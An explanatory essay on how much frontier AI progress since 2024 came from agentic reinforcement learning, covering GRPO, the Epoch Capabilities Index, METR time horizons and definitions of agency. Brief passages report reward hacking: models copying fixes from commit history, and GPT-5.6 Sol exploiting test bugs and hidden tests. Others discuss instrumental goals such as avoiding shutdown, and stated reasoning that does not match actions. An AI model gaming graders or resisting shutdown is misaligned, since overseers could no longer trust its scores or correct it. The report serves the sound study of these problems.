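# How far frontier AI progress since 2024 has depended on agentic reinforcement learning

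## The stages of training and what it means to depend on one

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Laboratories train it in stages, each of which adjusts the weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) produced by the previous stage. Before 2024, laboratories used most of their computing power on the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Since then, they have devoted a growing share to later stages, many of which use reinforcement learning (RL), where the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In some RL the model answers a single question, while in agentic RL it takes many actions in a code repository, terminal, browser or desktop, and sees the result of each before choosing the next.

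Models have improved faster since 2024 than before, at least on the tests that researchers track most closely. It is hard to tell how much agentic RL contributed, because several things changed within the same few months and AI labs publish little about how they train their models.

### How a laboratory makes a model

In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text and other data. The result is a base model. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes this as imitation, since the model learns to continue a document as its human author would have. It illustrates the weakness of imitation with an experiment from around 2009, in which Stephane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network to copy his button presses in a racing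 game. Ross drove well, so his recordings held few examples of a car near the edge of the track. When the network drifted slightly off line, it faced a situation it had hardly seen, made a worse mistake, and soon left the road. Ross and his adviser described the problem as compounding errors.

Understanding AI says the same fault probably affected BabyAGI and AutoGPT, two programs from the spring of 2023 that prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop to try to make it carry out long projects. GPT-4 could usually write a reasonable to-do list but could not reliably complete the tasks on it.

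Mid-training still teaches the model to predict the next token, but on data that the laboratory selects or synthesises for this stage. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for Epoch AI's newsletter, report that this data can include successful attempts from earlier RL. A model may therefore have trained on some of the output of agentic RL before anyone runs RL on it.

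Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) again trains the model by imitation, but on a smaller set of chosen examples. These may be good answers or whole trajectories, which are full records of an agent's reasoning, its actions and what the software returned. SFT can use a single good trajectory, whereas RL needs several attempts that differ in quality. One start-up founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories behind the frontier lean towards SFT because large RL pipelines are hard to build, while adding data to an SFT mix is easy.

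RL from human feedback (RLHF) came into use before ChatGPT was first released in 2022. Human raters pick the better of two responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the main model. According to Understanding AI, by 2025 RLHF was used mainly to adjust the tone and length of responses and to keep them from causing offence.

In the stage that has grown since 2024, a check of the model's answers replaces the raters' preferences. OpenAI trained o1, which it first released in preview in September 2024, on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek did much the same for R1 in January 2025 and published a description of the training. Software can grade the answers, so a model can make millions of attempts without waiting for a person. DeepSeek also saw R1 write out more reasoning before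 answering as training went on, and with longer reasoning the model solved harder problems.

### Environment, task and grader

Barber and Denain define an RL environment as the actions a model can take plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task is a prompt and a grader.

A mathematics question involves hardly any environment. The prompt might ask for the last three digits of 7 to the power of 100. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and receives nothing back until the grader compares its answer with the correct answer, 001.

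A bug fix needs more setup. The lab takes a past version of a code repository in which some tests fail and installs it in an isolated copy of an operating system. The model can open and edit files and run commands, and it sees the output each time. When it stops, the grader runs the tests to check that those that failed now pass and the rest still pass.

Models can exploit flaws in graders of this kind. For instance, a repository may still contain its later commit history, so a model can find the real fix and copy it. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to such reward hacking as the most important feature of a good environment.

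To turn scores into learning, many laboratories compare attempts at the same task with one another. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a well-known method. Suppose the model tries the bug fix eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. GRPO gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

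- each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The update then makes the tokens of the two successful attempts more likely and those of the six failures less likely, in proportion to these numbers. In the simplest version, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a successful bug fix took forty commands and ten were pointless, the update reinforces those ten along with the rest. This undeserved credit averages out only over many groups.

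If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Interviewees therefore wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Larger groups help: at a pass rate of 2.5%, eight attempts have about an 18% chance of including a success, and 64 attempts have about an 80% chance. But no group is large enough if the model never solves the task, so the training before RL determines which tasks RL can work on.

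### How the speed-up shows in the measurements

The claim that progress sped up rests mostly on two measurements. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents it as a way to track progress over longer periods than a single benchmark allows.

The method is like marking an exam whose questions differ in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a companion index of mathematics benchmarks. A model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The fit estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5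 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two joined straight lines to the 17 models that set a record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. The slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, described in the headline as a 90% acceleration, and the bend fell on 8 April 2024. The 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1. The interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which counts against crediting reasoning models with the acceleration, because OpenAI did not release o1-preview until September 2024. The method may explain part of this mismatch, since two joined lines cannot represent a sudden jump, and a jump in September could pull the bend earlier.

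Epoch AI's April 2026 study allowed for a jump by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. This fitted best on three of four measures, with a one-off step up followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such conditions, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. In an update using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. It counted every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the label partly reflects release date.

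It is less clear what a point on the index means. *General capability*, a forum essay on such scales, likens the ECI to IQ, in that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals and a ten-point step low on the scale need not equal one higher up. The essay also objects that people build and choose benchmarks in response to what models can do.

The other measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled people attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work,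 not how long the agent can run unattended. It also does not mean that the agent succeeds half the time on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the enlarged task suite of January 2026 to estimate growth of about ten times a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months, compared with about three times a year before 2024. Epoch AI's fit to METR's data shows a smaller acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024.

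The measure no longer works well at the top of its range. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with this suite, and that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests so often that its horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those attempts. METR (2026) traced one exploit to a submission that revealed a task's hidden tests. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, rejects the measure more broadly, arguing that the tasks are contrived and the human sample is small and unrepresentative.

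METR has since extended the suite, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new evaluation on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes longer and more open-ended tasks. It reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that results are weaker on work that requires judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

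That unevenness affects what anyone can claim about RL. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that show an acceleration lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and where laboratories have focused their RL. The speed-up to be explained is therefore in checkable work, and its size elsewhere is unknown.

### Share, replaceability and necessity

The claim that progress "depended" on agentic RL can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

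The claim can be about share, meaning how much of the gain on some measure came from agentic RL. This version is the hardest to make precise, although it sounds the simplest. In an invented example, a model starts with a time horizon of 10 minutes. A larger pretraining run alone would double the horizon, agentic RL alone would triple it, and the two together raise it to 60 minutes, a gain of 50. If the laboratory scales up pretraining first, RL adds 40 of those minutes, or 80%. If it runs RL first, RL adds 20, or 40%. Removing only RL from the finished model shortens the horizon by 40 minutes, and removing only the extra pretraining shortens it by 30, which together exceed the whole gain.

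Neither order is the correct one. If the stages' effects multiply, RL's share on a logarithmic scale is 61% in either order. But the effects of real stages probably don't simply multiply. As the GRPO example showed, RL adds nothing on a task that the starting model never solves, and the same RL may add a great deal once better pretraining raises the pass rate to 3%. In that case, RL's share has no fixed value, and anyone publishing a percentage has to specify the starting model and the baseline.

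Saying that progress depended on agentic RL can also mean that the gain would not have come by another route. Agentic RL might account for most of a measured improvement and still be replaceable, if SFT on good trajectories would have reached the same score. Understanding AI describes a 2025 study by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities that compared imitation with RL. On problems like those in training, imitation usually made faster progress. On less familiar problems, the imitating models got worse with more training, while the RL models did almost as well as on familiar ones. Even if imitation does reach the same score, the good trajectories may come from another laboratory's model that was itself trained with agentic RL. In that case, the field still depended on agentic RL, although the imitating model was trained without it.

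Saying that progress depends on a training stage can also mean that the stage is necessary for certain tasks. A model might reach the top of a mathematics benchmark without any agent training, yet be useless at spreadsheets until it has practised on them. An index that averages dozens of benchmarks can completely hide this dependence.

### Evidence and confounds

The most direct evidence available comes from comparing models that share a base. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, built on the same base model, less than a month later. Epoch AI's September table lists V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7, a gap of 6.6 points, or nearly six months of frontier progress at 14 points a year. METR's early estimates were 18.5 minutes for V3 (with an interval from 9 to 34) and 26.9 minutes for R1 (from 13 to 51). Each estimate lies inside the other's interval, so R1's gain on agent tasks is doubtful,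 although its gain on the index is clear. Of two July 2025 versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the one that answers directly scores 139.0 on the index and the one that reasons at length scores 144.8.

An ablation, in which a laboratory trains a model twice and leaves out one ingredient the second time, gives cleaner evidence about how much of the gain came from that ingredient and whether something else could replace it. The runs are expensive at frontier scale, and a result on a small model may not hold for a large one. Disclosed budgets are weaker evidence because they show only what a laboratory spent on a stage, which may not reflect how much the stage improved the model.

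Even a comparison of models built on the same base mixes the effects of training with those of inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. R1 was trained differently from V3, and it also writes far more before answering. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that without chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer), frontier models such as GPT-5.5 reach 50% reliability only on questions that take people about three minutes, and that this horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so subtracting one trend from the other would not isolate the effect of written reasoning, but the contrast suggests that much of the recent gain depends on it. That gain depends on RL as well as inference compute, because RL trained the models to use the extra tokens well.

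Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, makes it hard to tell where a gain came from. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 on Epoch AI's index, and the October version scored 134.3. According to Understanding AI, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had trained a larger Claude 3.5 Opus, kept it private, and used it to generate data and judge outputs for the improved Sonnet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that a larger or more expensive model had any part in training 3.5 Sonnet. In the denial, which Epoch AI quotes, he does not distinguish between the two versions. Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts.

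Harness changes are easier to overlook. A harness is the program around the model that supplies its tools, returns their results and manages what stays in its context. METR chooses a harness for each model after trials on a small set of tasks, so a later model's score may reflect a better harness as well as better weights. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) moved to new evaluation infrastructure and a larger task suite at the same time, and re-estimated 14 models. The new estimates mostly fell within the old intervals, which is reassuring about the trend, though those intervals were wide.

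Secrecy makes all of this worse, and it extends to the suppliers. A founder at one supplier told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" whether customers used its environments for RL or to produce trajectories for imitation. A billion dollars' worth of environments could therefore be used for SFT and mid-training as well as RL.

The newest confound is AI-assisted research. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the ECI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The finding relies on models that Anthropic has not released.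 In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that one could argue from the public models alone that there was one step up, at Claude Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. If the guess is right, agentic RL can raise the next model's score indirectly, by producing agents good enough at research to improve their successor's pretraining, data and graders. A before-and-after test of that successor would miss this effect.

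## Whether single-turn reasoning RL counts as training an agent

Any estimate of how much agentic RL has contributed depends on which training counts as agentic. Single-turn reasoning RL, the kind that produced DeepSeek's R1, is the difficult case. The model gets no feedback between receiving a problem and having its answer scored, so it doesn't practice using tools or recovering from a failed command. But it does learn to plan, check its work and drop approaches that lead nowhere, which agents also need to do.

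R1 scores 6.6 points higher than V3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That lead is a gain from agentic RL if R1's training counts as agent training; otherwise, it shows how far a model can get without agentic RL.

### Two descriptions of the same attempt

RL researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward. The policy, here the language model, picks the actions. The horizon, T, is the number of actions before the task ends. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the policy has access to only part of the state, as when a browser shows one page of a large website.

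Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, use these terms to separate agentic RL from earlier RL on language models. In the earlier kind, the state is the prompt, the action is the entire response, and the episode ends as soon as the model has responded, so T = 1. Training maximises the expected reward for that one action a:

J = E[ r(a) ]

In agentic RL, T is greater than 1. At step t the model receives an observation of the state s_t and takes an action a_t, and the environment moves to a new state with probability P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). Training maximises the expected sum of rewards over the episode:

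J = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Actions can be plain text, which leaves the environment unchanged, or tool calls that fetch information or change the environment.

Zhang and colleagues call the earlier kind of RL "preference-based" but include R1's rule-based rewards in it, so by their definition R1's training was not agentic. They don't apply this distinction consistently. Their survey excludes RL that only raises scores on static benchmarks, yet it lists reasoning as an agentic capability and mathematics as an application.

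The same response can also be described as a long episode. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines a token-level MDP in which the state is the prompt plus every token so far and the action is the next token. Chenchen Zhang, an independent researcher, reports in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) that R1 writes about 23,000 tokens on average for a problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. A response of that length is one step if the whole response counts as the action, or about 23,000 steps if each token does. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on stabilising RL for language models, notes that both descriptions are widely used.

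For a maths problem, the two descriptions can lead to exactly the same training. Take the question from earlier about the last three digits of 7 to the power of 100. The probability that the model writes a particular response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a response had only three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability would be 0.36. The update works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a prompt x and a response y of L tokens:

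log π(y | x) = Σ log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}), summed from t = 1 to L

Reinforcing the response as one action therefore means reinforcing each of its tokens by the same amount. The total reward is also the same whether the whole response or each token counts as an action, if the reward arrives only at the end and the discount factor γ is 1. With γ at 0.999, a reward after 23,000 tokens would shrink to about a ten-billionth of its size. Rafailov and colleagues note that RLHF typically uses no discount.

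The choice of description affects which algorithms make sense. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often treats the whole response as one action, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually learns to estimate the value of each partial response and can give every token its own advantage. A laboratory could move from a one-step to a many-step view by switching from GRPO to PPO on the same maths problems. The task would stay the same, so the number of steps can't by itself show whether training is agentic.

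A more informative test is whether the model wrote every token after the prompt. In an agentic trajectory, some of those tokens come from the environment, such as the output of a command. The trajectory's probability therefore includes the environment's responses as well as the model's choices, but the environment's probabilities don't depend on the model's weights, so they drop out of the update. *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for training agents, excludes the environment's tokens with a mask that is 1 for tokens in the model's actions and 0 for everything else. In a maths attempt without tools, the mask is 1 for every token after the prompt.

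This also makes the two kinds of training differ in practice. To test whether one line of a maths solution mattered, a researcher can give the model the text up to that line and let it continue, though Chenchen Zhang warns that this does not perfectly restore the model's internal state. For an agent, the researcher must also restore the files, web pages or other surroundings to their state at that point.

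### The case for calling it agent training

One argument that single-turn reasoning RL counts as training an agent is that each token the model writes is an action with later consequences, because it changes the text the model reads next. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes the choice of the next token as an action from an "agentic decision-making point of view". For example, if a model writes that it will work with remainders modulo 1,000, that line affects the rest of its solution, much as opening a particular file affects what a coding agent does next.

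Writing one token after another is too broad a criterion for an agent, because models trained with RLHF also did this, including models that only wrote polite summaries. By that criterion, laboratories were already training agents before ChatGPT, and agentic RL was not new in 2024.

A better argument is that single-turn RL trains the model to use means to an end. The grader checks only the final answer, so training reinforces whatever tends to produce correct answers. On hard problems that includes making a plan, checking a calculation and going back after a mistake. None of these steps is rewarded on its own, and the model takes them because they lead to a correct answer.

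*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) models this idea formally by adding "thought actions" to an ordinary MDP. A thought action earns no reward and leaves the outside world unchanged, but it changes the policy's thought state, which can change how it acts. The paper's example has ten positions in a row, with the goal at the right end. The starting policy always walks left in one thought state and right in the other.

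Suppose the policy is five steps from the goal, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. Walking left yields nothing. Switching thought state and then walking right yields 0.9^5, or 0.59, so the first round of learning makes the policy "think" before it moves. But walking right immediately would yield 0.9^4, or 0.66, and after ten rounds the policy has learned to do this in both thought states and no longer thinks. Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal policy in their model never takes a thought action, since thinking only delays the reward. They also prove that a policy learns to take a thought action only where it leads to a thought state with a higher expected reward.

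Both sides can use this result. It shows that rewarding only outcomes can produce thinking. It also shows that the thinking depends on what the policy could already do, so RL may be selecting problem-solving habits that the model had learned by imitation. The proof that thinking disappears probably doesn't carry over to language models. The ten-position policy can store the right move for every position, but a language model can't store the answer to every problem and does a limited amount of computation per token. Frontier models have short time horizons without written reasoning, which suggests that they still need it.

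There is also evidence that outcome rewards don't always lead to good reasoning. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on simple games and a simulated shop. Models prompted to reason often went back to choosing actions directly when reasoning brought no clear advantage. When the reward reflected only success, some wrote reasoning that didn't match the state of the game. The first finding is compatible with the argument for "yes", because reasoning that is a means to an end should disappear when it stops helping. The second is a difficulty for that argument, because the plan a model writes may not be the one it follows.

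The argument must next show that a system that uses means also has a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defends such a step. It describes RL as a search for a policy that maximises expected future reward, and calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed in this sense because it prefers winning to losing. A model that has only learned the distribution of human text is not, but instruction tuning and RLHF typically make it so. By the same reasoning, RL on maths problems creates a preference for correct answers over incorrect ones.

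They also argue that a goal-directed system acquires instrumental goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off, because these help it achieve almost any other goal. They therefore propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that estimates probabilities and has no reward to maximise. In their view, training RL agents entirely in simulation would not remove the concern.

One objection is that rewarding a result doesn't guarantee the model pursues that result. Bengio and colleagues discuss an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the end of the level, and when researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It had still learned some goal, though not the intended one. A more serious objection is that their notion of a preference is very broad. They say a classifier has a preference if its training gives one class twice the weight of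 another, and few people would call that classifier an agent.

They call a system agentic only if it has intelligence and affordances, meaning the actions open to it, as well as goal-directedness. A maths model in training has a great deal of intelligence but almost no affordances. They point out that a system that only answers questions can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. In automated maths training, however, a program checks the answers, and no reward depends on what a person does with them.

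### The case against

Changing the world may make a system more of an agent, but it is a poor minimum requirement. Those who don't count single-turn reasoning RL as training an agent can point out that a maths attempt changes nothing outside the text, but this test would also exclude web search, in which an agent may read fifty pages without altering any of them. Zhang and colleagues count actions that only acquire information as part of agentic RL.

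A more important difference is that a maths model receives no observations while it works, whereas an agent has to respond to new information from its environment. The maths model can react to its own writing. It samples each token with some randomness, so it may make a slip, read it back and correct it, and it can also derive new results by calculation. But its writing gives it no new information about the outside world. If the model is wrong about how many arguments a function takes, it can reason for 20,000 tokens without discovering the mistake, whereas a coding agent discovers it when the program fails.

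If responding to observations is a separate skill, it may need different training. Wang and colleagues offer limited evidence that it does. PPO and GRPO brought early gains in their games, but training often collapsed into repetitive phrases, and they conclude that single-turn methods may not adapt directly to agents that act over several turns. However, training also collapsed in a game with only one turn, a choice between uncertain payoffs, and did not collapse in the shop, which has several turns and the most realistic content.

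Cheng and colleagues also obtained large gains with the ordinary algorithms. Using GRPO, they raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on simulated household tasks from 7% to 81% in familiar settings and from 3% to 75% in unfamiliar ones. Agentic RL differs from single-turn RL in the situations in which the model practises, and does not seem to need a fundamentally different update rule.

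The third reason for answering "no" is that the reward doesn't depend on the state of a world. In the example, the grader compares the model's answer with 001, and nothing the model writes can change the correct answer. When an agent fixes a bug, the grader inspects a repository that the agent has altered. The relevant difference is whether the model's actions change something the grader examines other than the answer itself. A critic could object that "world" is vague, since a repository is also text and a chess position can be written out in a line, but this difference doesn't require anything physical.

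The case against counting single-turn reasoning RL as agent training is persuasive about interaction, but it does little to weaken the argument about goals, because a model can pursue a correct answer single-mindedly without interacting with anything. Single-turn reasoning RL seems to train a model to pursue a result over many dependent steps, which is one part of being an agent, but not to find things out or deal with consequences.

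### What definitions of agency imply

Philosophers and computer scientists define agency in ways that lead to different answers about these parts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" as treating something as an agent if it is useful to understand its behaviour as trying to achieve an objective. A reasoning model easily meets this definition, because someone who assumes that it is trying to get the right answer can predict that it will check a doubtful calculation. Chess programs and many chatbots also meet it, so it doesn't distinguish R1 from earlier models.

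Kenton and colleagues propose a stricter test, under which a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right but slips to the opposite side a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.70 (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this, it will go left instead. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not move if the pipe became wider.

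Under this test, Kenton and colleagues count the RL training process as an agent but, in general, not the finished policy. The policy's weights are fixed, so it usually won't adapt to new conditions, whereas retraining under those conditions produces a different policy. If a maths grader began to reward only answers in binary, retraining would produce a model that answered in binary. The same would hold for training in a terminal, so applying the test to the training process doesn't distinguish single-turn reasoning RL from agentic RL.

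The test may separate agentic RL from single-turn reasoning RL when it is applied to a finished language model. Such a model can change its behaviour within an attempt even though its weights are fixed, for example by reading the error when a familiar command fails and trying another. Agentic RL rewards a model for doing this well, while single-turn maths training gives it no chance to learn that an action has had an unexpected effect.

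Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a yes-or-no definition. They list four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification, or how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so
- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world without a person in between
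- goal-directedness, or how far it acts as if it had been built to achieve a measurable objective
- long-term planning, or how far its decisions depend on one another over time

A reasoning model scores fairly high on all four characteristics except directness. The prompt sets a problem and leaves the method open, training aims at a measurable objective, and one decision can affect thousands of later tokens. But the model has no direct impact until someone connects it to tools. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed agents, uses the same four characteristics to explain why agents bring new risks. It stresses that agents can cause harm directly, whereas chatbots often cause it through users who act on their output.

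Directness can come from the harness. AutoGPT made GPT-4 more of an agent in this sense without changing the model's weights. Because a model can work as an agent without having been trained as one, a definition of an agent can't fully determine what counts as agentic training.

### Five test cases

Five tasks show where these criteria differ. The maths problem without tools gives the model no observations and no environment to change, so training on it counts as agent training only under the token view and the argument from goals.

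If the model has a Python interpreter, it can find the last three digits of 7^100 by running a line of code and reading the result before it answers. Formally, training it to do this is agentic RL, because the model receives an observation and the horizon is above 1. Yet it could reach the same answer by reasoning alone: 7^4 = 2,401 ends in 401, and 401^5 ends in 001, so 7^20 ends in 001 and so does 7^100. The interpreter saves work and prevents slips. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on school maths problems with a tool for running code, and GRPO raised accuracy from 53% to 83%. Their reward also included a component for correct format, so part of that gain may come from learning how to call the tool.

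In a single-shot code patch task, the prompt contains a bug report and the relevant files, the model writes one patch, and the grader applies it and runs the tests. The reward depends on how the patched software behaves, which makes the task closer to real work than the maths problem with Python. But the model never sees the result, so the horizon is 1. If the laboratory shows it the failed tests and allows one more try, the horizon becomes 2 and the training becomes agentic by the formal definition. That is still far fewer turns than in one software-engineering set-up that Chenchen Zhang cites, where agents took about 64 turns and used 131,000 tokens per task.

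Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs, and its compiler checks whether each step is valid. If the compiler only grades the finished proof, the task resembles the single-shot patch. If it returns error messages that the model can use to revise the proof, the task resembles the maths problem with Python. A real model may depend heavily on these messages, even though they follow logically from what it wrote and a perfect reasoner could do without them. Responding to a long series of errors is also good practice for programming.

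Web search differs because a model can't work out what is on an unread page by reasoning. It has to identify what it doesn't know, choose a query and judge whether to believe the results. Cheng and colleagues also trained their model to answer questions that require several searches, and its accuracy rose from 26% to 59%. Few people would deny that this is agentic, even though the model doesn't change anything on the web.

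### A scale for the later cases

Training tasks fit better on a scale than in two categories. The levels below apply to tasks rather than models, because one model may train on tasks at several levels.

| Level | What comes back before the model finishes | What the grader examines | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: text only | Nothing | The answer as text | Maths without tools |
| 1: executed answer | Nothing | What happens when software runs or checks the answer | Single-shot patch; Lean proof checked once |
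| 2: computing tool | Results that the model could in principle work out | Usually the final answer | Maths with Python; Lean with error messages |
| 3: outside information | Facts that the model can't derive from the prompt | Usually the final answer | Web search |
| 4: changing environment | Outside information and the effects of the model's own actions | The state that the model leaves behind | Bug fix in a terminal; work on a desktop |

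The order is partly a matter of judgement. Someone who cares most about real consequences might rank a patch that software executes above a calculation in Python. The number of turns also matters within a level, since one retry gives much less practice than sixty turns.

If agentic RL means training in which a model acts repeatedly and sees the result of each action, the boundary falls between levels 1 and 2. This boundary is useful because readers can apply it from a description of the training, without deciding whether a model really has goals. However, it counts some modest tool use as agentic, such as a single calculation in Python.

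The amount of progress credited to agentic RL can change with the definition of "agentic." In a hypothetical example, RL adds ten points to a model's score on an index: five from level 0, one each from levels 1, 2 and 3, and two from level 4. Agentic RL accounts for all ten points if every level counts, four if the model must see results before it finishes, three if those results must include outside information, and two if the model must also change its surroundings. The example assumes that each level's contribution can be separated, but real contributions overlap, and no laboratory has published such a breakdown.

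The widest boundary also makes the speed-up harder to explain. If all RL on language models is agentic, then laboratories were already using agentic RL in 2022, in the form of RLHF, well before progress accelerated. Its presence alone can't explain the change, though greater scale or better graders might. If the boundary is instead drawn between levels 1 and 2, R1's lead over V3 came from training without an environment, judging by DeepSeek's description, and agentic RL has to account for gains beyond that.

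A narrower definition of agentic RL tends to reduce the share of progress attributed to it, but makes it easier to test whether that progress required it. Researchers can train a model only at levels 0 and 1 and then test how well it works in a repository. Kimi-Dev, a coding agent made without agentic RL, comes close to such a test. Developers of most frontier models disclose too little for readers to assign a level. A laboratory that reports RL on coding tasks with automated tests could mean single-shot patches at level 1 or long terminal sessions at level 4.

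## OpenAI from GPT-4o to GPT-5: gains on a base model reported to be unchanged

Comparing models that share a base model is one way to measure what later training adds. OpenAI's models from GPT-4o (May 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) may allow something close to this comparison. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o's base model, and post-training and larger RL runs alone drove OpenAI's progress for 18 months. If this is right, these models show how much a laboratory can gain without a new pretraining run. Because OpenAI began training with tools partway through this period, they also give a rough idea of how much of the gain was agentic.

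### The evidence for a shared base

Kourabi and Patel write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that often reports details the laboratories haven't published. They may have good sources, but they name none and give no evidence for this claim. Their earlier *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) said that OpenAI made o1 by running RL on GPT-4o, but it adds no independent support because the same two people wrote it.

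OpenAI's own documents don't show whether the base model changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The announcements of o1 and o3 don't name a base model. The *GPT-5 system card* lists gpt-5-main, the model that answers quickly, as the successor to GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, but a successor can have the same base model or a new one.

Knowledge cutoffs, the dates after which a model has seen little or no text, give a partial check on whether the base model changed. OpenAI's developer documentation lists a cutoff of October 2023 for both GPT-4o and o1, June 2024 for o3 and September 2024 for GPT-5. So o3 and GPT-5 either had a new base model or were trained substantially further on newer text. Kourabi and Patel favour further training, and say that OpenAI updates its cutoffs by continued mid-training. They guess that it uses five to ten trillion tokens, or five to ten times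 what Meta used to mid-train a recent model. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion. If the guess is right, "the same base model" means only that training started from the same weights, and some of the later gains may come from trillions of tokens of additional next-token prediction. Kourabi and Patel also report that OpenAI feeds data from its post-training programmes back into mid-training. So even on their own account, the claim that post-training "alone" produced the gains is too strong.

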